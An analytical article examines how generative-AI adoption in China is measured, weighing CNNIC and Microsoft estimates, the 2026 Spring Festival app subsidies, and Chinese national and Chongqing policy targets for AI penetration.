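# Consumer AI use in China, government adoption targets and the 2026 Spring Festival subsidies

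## The claim that China lags in AI use

Estimates of how many people in China use generative AI (software, such as chatbots, that produces text, images, video or code on request) differ widely. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) put the share at 16.3 percent of working-age people in the second half of 2025. The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), the official body that surveys internet use, counted 602 million users that December, or 42.8 percent of the population, according to Xinhua's *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026). The gap has since widened. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimated 16.4 percent for the first three months of 2026, while CNNIC's rate had passed 50 percent by the middle of the year, according to *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人* by the Xinhua reporter 王 (2026).

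In a February article in The Wire China (2026), a magazine on Chinese business and the economy, staff writer Savannah Billman argued that China uses AI much less than the United States and other major markets do, despite its strong AI industry, and remains far from the level of use its government wants. Her claim depends on which of the figures above is closer to the truth. Lunar New Year promotions prompted the article, as China's largest internet companies gave money and free drinks to people who tried their AI apps.

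### The holiday, the red packets and the apps

The Lunar New Year, or Spring Festival, is China's most important annual celebration, when families gather. In 2026 it fell on February 17, during a nine-day official holiday that began on February 15, according to CCTV+'s *China-Spring Festival/AI Apps* (2026). Hundreds of millions of families celebrate it, and the Jamestown Foundation notes that for many of them New Year's Eve is incomplete without the Spring Festival Gala, a state television variety show that runs for more than four hours.

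People also customarily give each other red packets, small envelopes of cash that carry a blessing. The electronic version is a gift of money sent through an app, and companies have used it as a promotion since 2014, according to Pekingnology (2026), a newsletter on Chinese affairs. Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, had launched a payment service called WeChat Pay in August 2013. Over seven days of the 2014 holiday, users claimed about 40 million packets. More than 8 million people opened WeChat Pay and linked a bank card to it, because they could not collect the money without setting up the service first. Alibaba's rival wallet, Alipay, gave away 200 million yuan in the same week.

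In 2026 the companies used the same method to get people to use AI apps. Caixin Global (2026) lists 3 billion yuan from Alibaba, 1 billion from Tencent and 500 million from Baidu.

The most popular of the apps, Doubao, belongs to ByteDance, which also owns the short-video services Douyin and TikTok. Doubao launched in August 2023 and led the Chinese market within a year. Qwen belongs to Alibaba, whose businesses include online shopping, food delivery and travel booking. During the holiday, Alibaba promoted Qwen as an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks. For example, a customer typed a request for milk tea into the chat, and the app placed the order. Tencent's Yuanbao can join a group conversation as an extra participant, which suits Tencent because its main product is a messaging app. Baidu has built its assistant, Ernie, into its search engine, the dominant one in China.

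DeepSeek is much smaller than its rivals and has far less money, but its models drew worldwide attention at the start of 2025, and Pekingnology counts its app among those with at least 100 million monthly users.

### The argument in steps

By Billman's count, more than 90 percent of the Chinese population is online, so a lack of internet access cannot be what keeps most people from using AI. Yet the leading Chinese AI apps have fewer regular users than the leading American ones, and Microsoft puts AI use in the country as a whole at only 16.3 percent. Billman argues that good products are available too. Chinese companies make models that compete with the best abroad and adapt them to Chinese users. By mid-2025, developers on Hugging Face, an international site for sharing AI models, were downloading more models from China than from any other country. She concludes that the shortfall must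 lie in demand and that ordinary consumers "need a push", which the red packets provide.

The first premise overstates internet use, according to CNNIC's figures. Xinhua reports that 1.125 billion people, or 80.1 percent of the population, used the internet at the end of 2025, which leaves about 280 million offline. Lack of access therefore explains some of the non-use of generative AI, but not most of it. Even by CNNIC's generous count of AI users, more than 500 million people were online and did not use generative AI.

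App user counts are only an indirect measure of how AI use in China compares with use in the United States. The big American apps have customers all over the world, so their user counts include people in other countries. South Korea, for example, is the second-largest market for ChatGPT subscriptions, according to Microsoft. Chinese users are divided among several domestic apps, so no single app's count reflects total use in China.

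Microsoft's estimates put AI use at 16.3 percent in China, compared with 28.3 percent in the United States and 44.0 percent in France. China's figure equals the world average and is slightly above India's 15.7 percent. Billman's article compares China with both "other major markets" and "other developed markets," but only the second comparison fits these numbers well.

The most doubtful step is inferring weak demand from good products. Downloads on Hugging Face reflect what developers in many countries think of the models. They are little evidence of whether a retired factory worker in Henan would find a chatbot useful in her daily life. Adoption figures would look the same whether a technically excellent product did not suit most people's needs or the public had no interest in AI, but the first problem would call for a better app and the second for persuasion.

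The giveaways don't prove that consumers needed persuading either, because companies also pay for users when many people want a product and a rival might get them first. Tencent and Alibaba were fighting over the same customers in 2014, and Pekingnology credits Doubao with about 170 million monthly users in late 2025, before the holiday giveaways. Billman's own article contains evidence of rivalry. On February 13, the State Administration for Market Regulation told Alibaba, Baidu, Douyin, Tencent and others to keep their promotions in check. It feared that AI would become another case of "involution", the Chinese term for price competition so intense that it harms the firms in it.

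Some Chinese commentators drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same campaigns. In *Tech giants in massive Spring Festival push*, a China Daily report carried by The Star, industry experts suggested that the holiday could give China an early lead in consumer AI that American companies would find hard to copy. Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, pointed to the country's mobile payments and delivery networks, which let an AI system complete a purchase as well as recommend one. He called Alibaba's offer "a behavioral experiment" that cut the cost of a first try to almost nothing. Both Wang and Billman could be right, because Wang was forecasting and Billman was describing the position before the holiday. Neither thought the habit already existed across the population.

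The last part of her claim concerns the state. In October 2025 the Communist Party's Central Committee called for wider use of AI in industry, culture, public health and social governance, and The Wire China treats low adoption as a failure to meet that goal. The number of people who chat with Doubao is at best an indirect measure of progress toward it, since a hospital or a steel mill can adopt AI without any consumer opening an app.

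Billman acknowledges two measurement problems. Alibaba and DeepSeek publish open-weight models that anyone can download, alter and run independently, and user counts mostly leave out the people who use these adapted versions, which would make adoption look too low. Chinese internet companies also build AI into services that people already use, much as Google has done with Gemini, so a total of active users may include many people who never sought out AI. That could make adoption look too high. She does not estimate the size of either error, so the counts could be too low or too high overall.

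### What goes into an adoption rate

An adoption rate is the number of people who used generative AI in a stated period, divided by a stated population. Both numbers depend on choices that greatly affect the result.

The rate of AI use depends on the population counted. CNNIC's 602 million users are 42.8 percent of China's population but about 54 percent of its internet users. Journalists confuse the two rates. When CNNIC reported 515 million users for June 2025, TechNode (2025), a technology news site, described the 36.5 percent rate as a share of internet users, but it is a share of the whole population. The share of internet users would have been about 46 percent. Microsoft's rate, which it calls AI User Share or AI diffusion, covers only people aged 15 to 64. This probably does not explain why its figure is so much lower than CNNIC's, because leaving out small children and older people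 should raise the rate.

App companies report daily, weekly and monthly active users, meaning the accounts or devices that open an app at least once in that period. Longer periods include more occasional users. The choice of month can also make an app look much more or less popular. Qwen had 72 million monthly users in January 2026, 322 million in February, when Alibaba was paying for users' tea, and between 170 and 190 million after the offer ended, according to *AI App半年考* by the Beijing News reporters 杜 and 罗 (2026).

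Adding up the active users of each app also overstates the number of people who use them, because many people use more than one app and are counted once for each. The research firm QuestMobile counted 382 million monthly users for Doubao in May 2026, 167 million for Qwen and 130 million for DeepSeek (TechNode, 2026). Those three figures add up to 679 million, but QuestMobile's total for all apps of this kind was 499 million.

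That total of 499 million covers only standalone AI apps. QuestMobile separately counts AI plugins and the AI functions that device makers build into their products, and including them would raise the total. Whether AI features inside other products are counted can make a large difference. Pekingnology explains that Ernie's 202 million monthly users are people who pressed the Ernie button inside Baidu's existing search service, so they are already part of Baidu's search audience.

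Unlike someone who presses a button, a person who looks up a train time and finds an AI-written answer above the search results has used generative AI without choosing to. The company may log her as a user, while she might honestly tell a survey interviewer that she has never used it. Neither record is false, but they measure different things, and only the survey answer bears on whether people want AI.

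Even a well-measured adoption rate counts heavy and light users alike. In September 2026 the average Doubao user opened the app 72 times, while users of Qwen and Ernie opened theirs fewer than 20 times, according to QuestMobile data in 每日经济新闻's *AI入口大战接近尾声？* (2026). Two countries with the same adoption rate could differ as widely in how much their people use AI.

These choices can produce very different usage rates from the same facts, as a hypothetical country of 1,000 residents shows. Of those residents, 800 use the internet. In a given week 150 open a chatbot, over a month 240 do so at least once, and over six months 320 do. Another 80 never open a chatbot but receive AI-written answers in a search or shopping app.

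| Who counts as a user | Users | Population | Adoption rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened a chatbot in the past week | 150 | 1,000 residents | 15% |
| Opened a chatbot in the past month | 240 | 1,000 residents | 24% |
| Opened a chatbot in the past six months | 320 | 1,000 residents | 32% |
| Opened a chatbot in the past six months | 320 | 800 internet users | 40% |
| Opened a chatbot or received an AI-written answer in the past six months | 400 | 800 internet users | 50% |

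All five rates are correct, but comparing the 15 percent from one country with the 50 percent from another would not show that the second is ahead. For the same reason, CNNIC's 42.8 percent for China and Microsoft's 28.3 percent for the United States do not show that the Chinese use AI more. Billman's comparison avoids this problem because Microsoft applies one method to every country. But it holds only if the method works about as well in China as in the United States, and Our World in Data warns in *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) that Microsoft's coverage is limited in parts of China, which makes the estimate there less certain.

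## What Party and government documents ask for

Billman measured Chinese AI use against a Communist Party document from October 2025 that contains no adoption target. The figures commentators usually quote, 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, come from a government document released two months earlier. They concern AI agents and "intelligent terminals", the Chinese policy term for devices with AI functions, such as phones, computers, cars and glasses. The government document does not specify what the percentages are out of, so it is hard to tell how far China is from meeting them.

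### The State Council's opinions of August 2025

On August 26, 2025, the State Council (2025), China's cabinet, released its opinions on AI Plus, a programme to apply AI across the economy, public services and government. The name resembles "Internet Plus", a 2015 policy in which AI was only the eleventh sub-item, according to Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy.

Opinions of this kind are instructions to officials. The State Council addressed these to every provincial government and to all its own ministries, commissions and agencies. Ministries must comply, but *China's State Council Issues Strategic Guidance on AI*, from the American technology publication OODA Loop, goes too far in saying that enterprises and research institutions must as well. The closing section of the opinions asks each region and department to adapt its measures to local conditions, and it contains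 no penalty for missing a target.

The State Council set goals for 2027, 2030 and 2035, with numerical targets only for the penetration rate of new-generation intelligent terminals and agents, which is to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. AI is also to be widely integrated into science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and international cooperation by 2027, and the "intelligent economy" is to be a major source of growth by 2030. By 2035, China is to have entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and intelligent society".

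One section covers consumer services and products. For services, the State Council wants more apps that save people time or keep them company, and it supports intelligent assistants as a new way to reach other services. This passage is the closest to what Doubao and Qwen do. For products, it wants companies to develop connected cars, AI phones and computers, household robots, smart home devices and wearables. Other sections mention health assistants for residents, AI study companions, and the spread of AI products to rural areas. The State Council also includes a line encouraging everyone to learn about AI. The document sets no target for how many people should use a chatbot.

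The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the government's main planning agency, coordinates the programme. In a question-and-answer text that Geopolitechs translated, an NDRC official listed the obstacles as uneven understanding of AI, mismatches between supply and demand, and "last-mile" difficulties in putting applications to use. Billman's diagnosis was weak demand, whereas the official allowed that the industry may be supplying some things people don't need.

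### The Central Committee's recommendations of October 2025

On October 23, 2025, the Central Committee, which leads the Communist Party between its congresses, adopted its recommendations to the government for the 2026 to 2030 plan. An official English version is available as the CPC Central Committee's *Recommendations of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2025). The Party outranks the government, so the State Council and the provinces must write their own plans to fit these recommendations. The recommendations are much more general than those plans because they are meant to set priorities for them.

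AI Plus takes up one paragraph in item 14 of 61. The Central Committee asks for the programme to advance "across the board", with AI tools applied in industry, culture, public wellbeing and social governance. It also wants China to "gain the edge in AI industrial application". None of the 61 items contains a percentage for AI use. In item 15, on raising consumer spending, the Committee calls for new technologies to improve consumer goods but does not mention AI.

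The Wire China's list of four fields nearly matches the Central Committee's, except that it has "public health" where the official English version has "public wellbeing initiatives". The official category is much wider, since the same document's chapter on public wellbeing covers jobs, incomes, schools, pensions, housing and childcare as well as health.

The Central Committee did not set an adoption goal in October, so China could not have fallen short of one. Its recommendations also cover a period that began in January 2026, while Microsoft's 16.3 percent describes the second half of 2025, most of which had passed before the Central Committee met. Billman's own wording, that Chinese models had "a long way to go to meet government aspirations", is looser than "missed a target". As a remark about a five-year ambition for the whole economy, it is hard to dispute, but it would have been equally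 true of almost any adoption rate. Her argument would have been stronger if she had cited the August opinions, which at least contain a number and a date.

### The plan and the work report of March 2026

The National People's Congress, China's legislature, meets each March. In 2026 it considered both the five-year plan and the Government Work Report, in which the premier reviews the past year and sets tasks for the next.

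The plan turns the Central Committee's recommendations into state policy. EUCLERA, a project on Chinese legal reform, provides the full English text as *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*. The plan opens with 20 headline indicators, from economic growth to forest cover, none of which measures AI use. The closest is core digital industries' share of the economy, which is to rise from 10.5 percent in 2024 to 12.5 percent in 2030. A country could reach that figure by exporting more electronics, even if AI use at home did not grow.

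Eight of the 20 indicators are "binding" and the other twelve are "anticipatory", which affects how hard officials push to meet them. For binding indicators, such as the cut in carbon emissions per unit of output, the government divides up the task and assigns responsibility for each part. For anticipatory ones, including the share from digital industries, it promises only to create favourable policies and laws.

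The plan's chapters on AI contain no adoption percentage either, but they cover consumers. A box on AI Plus repeats the August wording on time-saving and companionship apps and on AI phones, computers and robots. It also adds "AI experience centers" where the public can try these products. Elsewhere the plan calls for continuing a national programme to improve people's digital skills.

The motive is partly economic. According to the plan, the tension between strong supply and weak demand in China is "acute". The government wants household consumption to make up a markedly larger share of the economy by 2030. Sales of AI phones and home robots would help with that whether or not buyers used the AI functions.

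Premier Li Qiang delivered the government work report on March 5, and the legislature approved it a week later, according to Xinhua's *China releases full text of government work report* (2026). Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026) reports that he promised to expand AI Plus and speed up the use of intelligent terminals and agents, but he gave no percentage. According to the work report's review of 2025, new kinds of intelligent terminals kept appearing, but it gives no figure for how many people had one.

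The two previous work reports also mentioned AI Plus, but not agents. Liu Qingfeng, chairman of the speech-technology company iFlytek and a member of the legislature, told China Daily (2026) that the report offered "very clear guidance" on large-scale commercial use of AI. His company sells AI products, so he had reason to welcome it. The report may have been clear enough for a company choosing what to build, but it did not specify whom or what statisticians should count.

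### What the 70 percent could measure

The United States Studies Centre, a research institute at the University of Sydney, found no guidance on how officials will measure penetration, and the wording allows several ways of measuring it.

The translation of the August opinions by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) uses "penetration rate" for 2027 and "adoption rate" for 2030, which suggests two different measures. The Chinese original, published by the State Council (国务院, 2025), uses the same word for both years, *pujilü* (普及率), meaning how common something has become. The original also covers terminals, agents "and other applications", a phrase the CSET version omits, so the list of things to count is open-ended.

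*Pujilü* can refer to people, as when CNNIC uses it for the share of the population that is online. Geopolitechs reads the target this way and predicts that AI assistants and AI hardware will become daily necessities for more than 70 percent of people in China, much as mobile payment did between 2015 and 2018.

The rate can also refer to devices, which come first in the State Council's phrase. China Daily explains that "intelligent terminals" are the physical carriers of AI, such as robots and AI-powered smartphones, as distinct from agents, which are software. On this reading, the rate would be the share of phones, computers and cars that have AI functions. For smart home equipment, the natural unit is the household, since one speaker or robot vacuum serves everyone who lives there.

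A fourth possibility is that the rate counts firms. In the industry section of its document, the State Council asks for wide use of terminals and agents in finance, law, logistics, trade and other services. A law office that runs an agent to check contracts would then count, even if none of its clients had ever used AI.

Whoever calculates the rate must also decide how to combine the items. Suppose that in a town of 1,000 adults, 600 own an AI phone and 300 use an agent, including 200 who do both. The rate is 70 percent if it counts the 700 adults with at least one of the two, but 20 percent if it counts only those with both.

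### Testing the target as a share of people

CNNIC's figures imply a population of about 1.4 billion, so 70 percent would be roughly 980 million people and 90 percent about 1.26 billion. The second number is larger than the entire online population of 1.125 billion at the end of 2025. If the 2030 target means nine in ten residents, China would have to bring some 140 million more people online and get every internet user, including children, to use AI agents or devices. The State Council may have meant this, but it seems more likely that it had an easier measure in mind or had not chosen one.

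The 2027 target looks closer if any use of generative AI counts. CNNIC's total passed 700 million by the middle of 2026 and had been growing by about 90 million every six months. Three more gains of that size would bring it to just under 70 percent of the population at the end of 2027. Growth is likely to slow, however, because a growing share of the remaining non-users have either been online for years without using AI or are not online at all.

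Microsoft estimates that 16.4 percent of working-age people in China were using AI in early 2026, barely changed from the previous half-year. That share would have to more than quadruple in under two years to meet the government's target.

Anyone who uses a consumer agent also uses generative AI, so the share of people who use agents cannot be higher than the overall adoption rate, and it is probably much lower. Even if all of Qwen's 322 million users in February 2026 had ordered a drink through it, they would have made up about 23 percent of the population. In the months after Alibaba's offer ended, Qwen's users made up 12 to 14 percent of the population, and many of them presumably only asked it questions. Users of other companies' agents would add to this, though many would be the same people.

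If the 70 percent target is measured as the share of people who use agents, it was still far from being met in 2026, though the deadline has not passed.

### Testing the target as a share of devices

A device target would be easier to reach, especially if officials count devices sold rather than devices in use. People keep their phones for years, so AI devices make up a much larger share of sales than of devices in use.

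Suppose people replace their phones every four years, total sales are steady, and no phone in use has AI functions at the start. The share of phones in use that are AI phones is then the sum of their yearly shares of sales, divided by four. If AI phones make up 50 percent of sales in the first year, 70 percent in the second and 90 percent in the third, they will be 12.5 percent of phones in use after one year, 30 percent after two and 52.5 percent after three.

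| Year | AI phones as a share of sales | AI phones as a share of phones in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 70% | 30% |
| 3 | 90% | 52.5% |

In the second year, an official could truthfully announce 70 percent penetration even though only 30 percent of phone owners had an AI phone. The gap would be the same for computers and larger for cars, which last longer.

Manufacturers can also raise the figure. "New-generation" has no fixed meaning in the opinions, so a company might qualify an existing model by adding an assistant in a software update. Its customers would not have made any decision about AI, and their use of the assistant would range from daily to none, with some never noticing it.

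Device figures can also understate AI use. Doubao and its rivals run on ordinary smartphones, so a person with a five-year-old phone may use a chatbot every day without owning a device that the figures count. The sales share of AI phones helps show what manufacturers are doing, but it would neither support nor refute Billman's claim about what consumers do.

### A province that promised 70 percent by 2026

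Chongqing, a southwestern municipality of more than 30 million people with the rank of a province, has published two documents on how it will carry out AI Plus. They are the best evidence of what happens to the national target at lower levels of government.

The general office of Chongqing's city government issued an action plan, 重庆市人民政府办公厅's *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案* (2025), in December 2025 to implement the State Council's opinions. Chongqing promised to pass 70 percent a year before the national deadline and to be ten percentage points above the national target in 2027. The city's plan for 2026 to 2030, 重庆市人民政府's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), followed in July 2026 and set the same goal for 2030 as the central government's.

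| By | National target | Chongqing's target |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | None | Over 70% |
| 2027 | Over 70% | Over 80% |
| 2030 | Over 90% | Over 90% |

Chongqing's July plan has a table of 13 indicators, with a column for their 2025 levels. The column lists 392 AI companies, 85 high-quality datasets and 53 AI innovation platforms, but has a dash for the penetration rate. The city published no starting point for that rate, although it had promised seven months earlier to exceed 70 percent by 2026 and five months of that year remained.

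The missing baseline suggests that Chongqing had no official method for measuring the rate, though someone in Beijing may still have a definition of it. The State Council instructed Chongqing, among other governments, to act, so the city would have had every reason to use an official method if it had one. The July plan also commits the city to setting up a monitoring system for key AI indicators, in line with national arrangements, which would be unlikely if a working system for measuring the rate were already in place.

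The table's layout is a small clue to what local officials think the rate measures. They list it under "scenario-led" development, next to the number of settings where the city has deployed AI, such as traffic control and health services. That placement suits a count of deployments better than a survey of residents. It is weak evidence, though, because officials had to put the rate somewhere and none of the other groups (computing power, companies, safety and so on) fits it well.

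### How such targets work

Officials can act on the target even if they cannot measure it. The United States Studies Centre argues that the short deadline gives institutions across China a reason to start AI projects immediately. A ministry or city that has set up dozens of projects can show that it took the instruction seriously, whatever the final adoption figure is.

Ministries turn the general aim into tasks for their own sectors. In December 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and seven other bodies, including the education and commerce ministries and the agency that supervises state-owned companies, drew up opinions on AI in manufacturing, which MIIT (2026) posted in January. *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, as translated by CSET, includes goals that are easy to check, such as selecting 1,000 benchmark enterprises, which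 inspectors can count without having to define penetration.

Provinces divide the work among departments. Chongqing's action plan lists the departments responsible for each task. For example, the economy and information technology commission and the commerce commission share responsibility for encouraging AI phones, computers, appliances and glasses. The executive vice-mayor convenes the departments, and the city's development and reform commission runs the office that coordinates them. The plan lists no responsible department for the 70 percent target itself, so if the city misses it, every department can show that it did its own part.

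The target is also labeled anticipatory, and in practice it is not binding. Only two of Chongqing's 13 indicators are binding, and both concern content: at most 5 percent of training data may contain illegal information, and at least 90 percent of what models generate must pass inspection. A note under the table describes the indicators as guidance on direction. Officials who must choose between faster adoption and tighter control of content therefore know that only content control is compulsory.

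The policy affects state-owned companies through their performance reviews. When Chongqing assesses these companies, it adds their AI spending back to profit if the spending qualifies as research. A company that would have earned 100 million yuan but spent 10 million on AI research reports a profit of 90 million, but its managers get credit for 100 million. This keeps them from looking worse for investing in something that may take years to pay off.

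The government has less direct control over Alibaba, Tencent or ByteDance as sellers of consumer apps. Neither the August opinions nor the five-year plan's AI chapters set these companies a user quota. The documents do indicate where public money, government contracts and regulatory goodwill are likely to go, and private companies may follow because it is profitable. This makes it difficult to tell from a company's behaviour alone whether it is serving the policy or would have done the same without it.

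Ambitious targets can also encourage superficial or herd-like behaviour, meaning projects that officials launch because everyone else is doing so. The NDRC recognised this risk from the start, and its official said that coordination should prevent it. Chongqing's early deadline is an example of the pressure to outdo other places. Because there is no agreed measure of penetration, a local government that is behind schedule can pick whichever definition gives the best result, and a national average of such figures would mean very little.

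Earlier plans have had mixed results. The United States Studies Centre credits Made in China 2025, an industrial programme that began in 2015, with large gains in rail equipment, electric vehicles and renewable power, but finds weaker results in aviation and computer chips. In all of these fields the state was trying to get companies to make things, which it can encourage in many ways, such as through loans, land and public procurement. Persuading consumers, including retired people, to use chatbots is a different problem, and the programme's successes are not much of a guide to it.

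### Measures aimed at consumers in 2026

Most of the consumer measures in these documents aim to improve the products on sale. Besides the experience centres, the five-year plan promises programmes to modernise digital consumption. Under these programmes, the government will promote new intelligent products and write common standards for smart home devices. The standards should help buyers, since a lamp from one maker may not respond to a speaker from another. The plan also encourages households to replace older consumer goods with better ones, which can put AI devices into homes as a side effect.

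Chongqing's July plan is more detailed. The city will promote AI phones, computers, cars and wearables, and it wants shopping districts to offer AI sales guides and virtual fitting rooms. By 2030 it intends to set up 20 "future markets", along with 50 schools, 30 hospitals and 15 care homes equipped with AI. Residents will encounter AI in many of these places without having to choose or install an app.

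Chongqing plans neighbourhood services with AI assistants that help residents deal with official paperwork, understand government policies and arrange everyday errands. It will offer them first to older people, people with disabilities and those on low incomes, whom app companies find hard to reach. If this works, it could bring in people who have seen no use for a general chatbot. It would also test demand more fairly than giving away tea, because residents would return only if the assistant had solved a problem for them.

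The city's vouchers, by contrast, go to businesses. They help pay for renting computing power to train and run models or to label or analyse data. Chongqing is considering similar vouchers for tokens, the units of text AI companies use to bill for their models. Consumers may benefit later through cheaper or better services. Neither the national documents nor Chongqing's two plans include payments to people for trying a chatbot. AI companies offered such payments themselves during the holiday, and the market regulator responded by telling them to restrain their promotions.

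## Estimates from computer usage data

Billman's comparison of China with other countries depends on AI User Share, Microsoft's estimate of the share of working-age people who use AI. Microsoft calculates it from telemetry, the usage records that software sends back to its maker. Its researchers described the method in a November 2025 technical paper, and the company has since applied it to 147 economies. The method has a serious weakness in China because Microsoft's list of AI tools leaves out Doubao, the country's most popular.

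### How Microsoft calculates the share

Most of the data come from Windows computers. Microsoft draws on more than 1 billion of them, according to Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026). Our World in Data explains that anyone who visited an AI tool at least once during the period counts as a user.

Microsoft first excludes anyone with less than 90 minutes of recorded computer activity in a month. Any recorded activity counts toward the 90 minutes, so a person who spends two hours on spreadsheets and one minute on ChatGPT stays in the sample and counts as an AI user. The filter probably raises the estimate a little, since people who are often at a computer have more chances to try a chatbot.

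Microsoft then calculates the share of the remaining users who visited any of the AI tools on its list. For countries where most users decline to share their data, it blends the observed share with the global average. For example, if the global average were 16 percent and Microsoft weighted the two equally, an observed share of 30 percent would become 23 percent, and an observed share of 10 percent would become 13 percent.

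AIport's blog post *AI Diffusion or AI Visibility* argues that the measure's blending flattens regional differences and undercounts adoption. Blending does flatten regional differences, but it undercounts adoption only in countries where use is above the average, and it raises the figures for the rest.

To get from computer users to the whole working-age population, Microsoft multiplies the share by the proportion of people with access to a desktop computer or tablet. It then adds people who use AI on their phones, which its telemetry mostly doesn't cover, by assuming that AI use splits between phones and computers in the same way as general web traffic. If phones produce 60 percent of a country's web traffic and computers 40 percent, Microsoft assumes there are one and a half times as many AI users on phones as on computers.

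Microsoft caps this ratio. Where nearly all web traffic comes from phones, an uncapped ratio would multiply the figures from a small and perhaps unusual group of computer owners many times over, along with any measurement error. Finally, Microsoft subtracts the people who use AI on both kinds of device, so that each person counts once.

In simplified form, the calculation is:

AI User Share = (share of observed users who visited a listed tool × share of people with a computer × (1 + ratio of phone to computer traffic)) − share of people who use AI on both

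### A worked example

In a hypothetical country of 1,000 working-age people, 500 have a computer. Microsoft finds that 20 percent of the computer users it observes visited a listed AI tool, which gives 100 AI users on computers. Web traffic from phones is 1.5 times the traffic from computers, so Microsoft adds 150 AI users on phones. It then subtracts 60 people who use AI on both. The result is 190 people, or 19 percent, which in this example is also the true rate.

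If half of the AI users on both phones and computers used only an app missing from the list, every number in the calculation would fall by half, even though people would be using AI just as much as before.

| Step | Every AI user visits a listed tool | Half use only an unlisted app |
|---|---|---|
| Share of observed users who visited a listed tool | 20% | 10% |
| AI users on computers | 100 | 50 |
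| Added for phones | 150 | 75 |
| Subtracted for using both | 60 | 30 |
| Estimated AI users | 190 | 95 |
| AI User Share | 19% | 9.5% |
| True adoption rate | 19% | 19% |

The later steps can't correct the undercount, because each one multiplies a number that is already too low. The size of the undercount depends on how many people use *only* the unlisted app, since someone who chats with it every evening is still counted if they also tried ChatGPT once that month.

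### The figures since early 2025

China's AI adoption rate was about the world average at the start of 2025 but has since fallen behind. The table gives Microsoft's estimates for the world and six countries. The figures for the second quarter of 2026 come from IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口 AI 采用率 2026Q2 达 18.8%，环比增长 1%* (2026), a Chinese news report that gives no figure for China.

| Economy | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
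|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 25.9% | 30.7% | 37.1% | 40.6% |
| United States | 26.3% | 28.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% |
| Japan | 16.7% | 19.1% | 22.5% | 24.7% |
| Brazil | 15.6% | 17.1% | 19.1% | Not given |
| India | 14.2% | 15.7% | 17.6% | Not given |
| China | 15.4% | 16.3% | 16.4% | Not given |
| World | 15.1% | 16.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% |

China's 16.3 percent in the second half of 2025, the figure Billman cited, matched the world average. A quarter later, China was 1.4 percentage points below the average, and India had overtaken it. Japan's lead over China had grown from 1.3 points in early 2025 to 6.1 points. China fell from 61st in Microsoft's ranking to a tie for 67th with Guatemala and Peru.

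The gap with the United States is large in every period, but the two countries also differ greatly in income, which is strongly correlated with AI use. Microsoft's researchers found a correlation of 0.83 between countries' ranks by output per person and by AI User Share, where 1 would mean that the rankings matched perfectly. China's estimate of 15.4 percent for the first half of 2025 was unremarkable for its income. Its output per person is about $12,600, and the estimates for countries with roughly similar output were 12.7 percent in Kazakhstan, 16.7 in Mexico, 18.3 in Malaysia and 19.7 in Serbia.

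By early 2026 that was less true. Kazakhstan, Mexico, Malaysia and Serbia had each gained between 3 and 4.5 points, while China had gained 1. Taken at face value, Microsoft's data support a stronger claim than Billman's, that China was losing ground to middle-income countries as well as trailing rich ones.

The data also support her view that lack of internet access is a minor obstacle to AI use in China. Microsoft's researchers calculated a second rate for early 2025 that counted only people who were online. This raised the share of AI users in China only from 15.4 to 16.7 percent. In Zambia the share rose from 12 to 34 percent, so the main obstacle there was getting online.

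### The case for the measure

Microsoft says that no single metric is perfect but calls its own "the strongest cross-country measure available today". The claim is worth taking seriously because telemetry records what people did, whereas a survey depends on what they remember and whether they recognise a chatbot as generative AI.

Microsoft also uses the same method for every country, so some errors affect all countries alike and largely cancel out in a comparison. For example, if the 90-minute filter raises every country's rate by a similar proportion, it has little effect on the ranking.

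Computer usage data also let Microsoft's researchers observe a rise in Chinese AI use soon after DeepSeek released its model in January 2025, months before an annual survey would have shown it.

Other researchers rely on Microsoft's estimates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) used them to compare countries and noted that the data came largely from Windows users. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026), a study of how exposed national economies are to AI, used them for 106 countries, alongside data on the use of Claude in 114 countries and ChatGPT in 88. The Claude and ChatGPT data cannot replace Microsoft's for China, where American AI services face restrictions and account for little AI use.

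Microsoft is also developing the method. *Measuring AI Diffusion Across U.S. Geographies* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends it to American counties. Because small counties provide little data, the paper uses a statistical model to fill gaps with information from neighbouring counties. Using data from similar places is probably a better way to handle sparse data than blending it with a global average. China would be an obvious place to try this if Microsoft had enough data from the provinces.

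Microsoft's researchers checked their international estimates against outside evidence, with generally encouraging results. The five leading countries by AI User Share all ranked in the top 20 of several indexes of AI readiness or strength. Google searches also showed high interest in ChatGPT in Peru, Nepal, Pakistan and some other developing countries where Microsoft had found keen AI users. Rankings by ChatGPT traffic per internet user agreed with Microsoft's for several rich countries, including Singapore, Canada and the United States.

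These checks provide little evidence about China, because few people there use Google and ChatGPT isn't the leading AI product. A country can also be very strong in AI research and industry while most of its people never use a chatbot, as Billman argues is true of China. The method could therefore be badly wrong for China even if it is sound for Canada and Peru.

### Which apps count

The technical paper's appendix lists the 19 AI tools that Microsoft tracks. Ten are American, including ChatGPT, Claude, Google Gemini and Microsoft Copilot. Three are Russian, one is French and one is South Korean. The four Chinese tools are DeepSeek, Baidu's ERNIE Bot, Tongyi Qianwen (an earlier name for Alibaba's Qwen) and Xiaowei, apparently an older voice assistant from Tencent.

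Microsoft did not count Doubao, Yuanbao (Tencent's current chatbot) or Kimi (from the Beijing start-up Moonshot). Two of the four companies that spent heavily during the 2026 holiday were therefore promoting apps missing from its count.

Later editions give no sign that Microsoft has corrected this. Our World in Data lists the same 19 tools for the second half of 2025. Microsoft's report on the first quarter of 2026 cites the November 2025 paper for its method and mentions no additions.

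Even for the Chinese tools on the list, coverage may be partial. Microsoft's entry for ERNIE Bot refers to a separate website, and people who use Ernie inside Baidu's search engine may never visit it.

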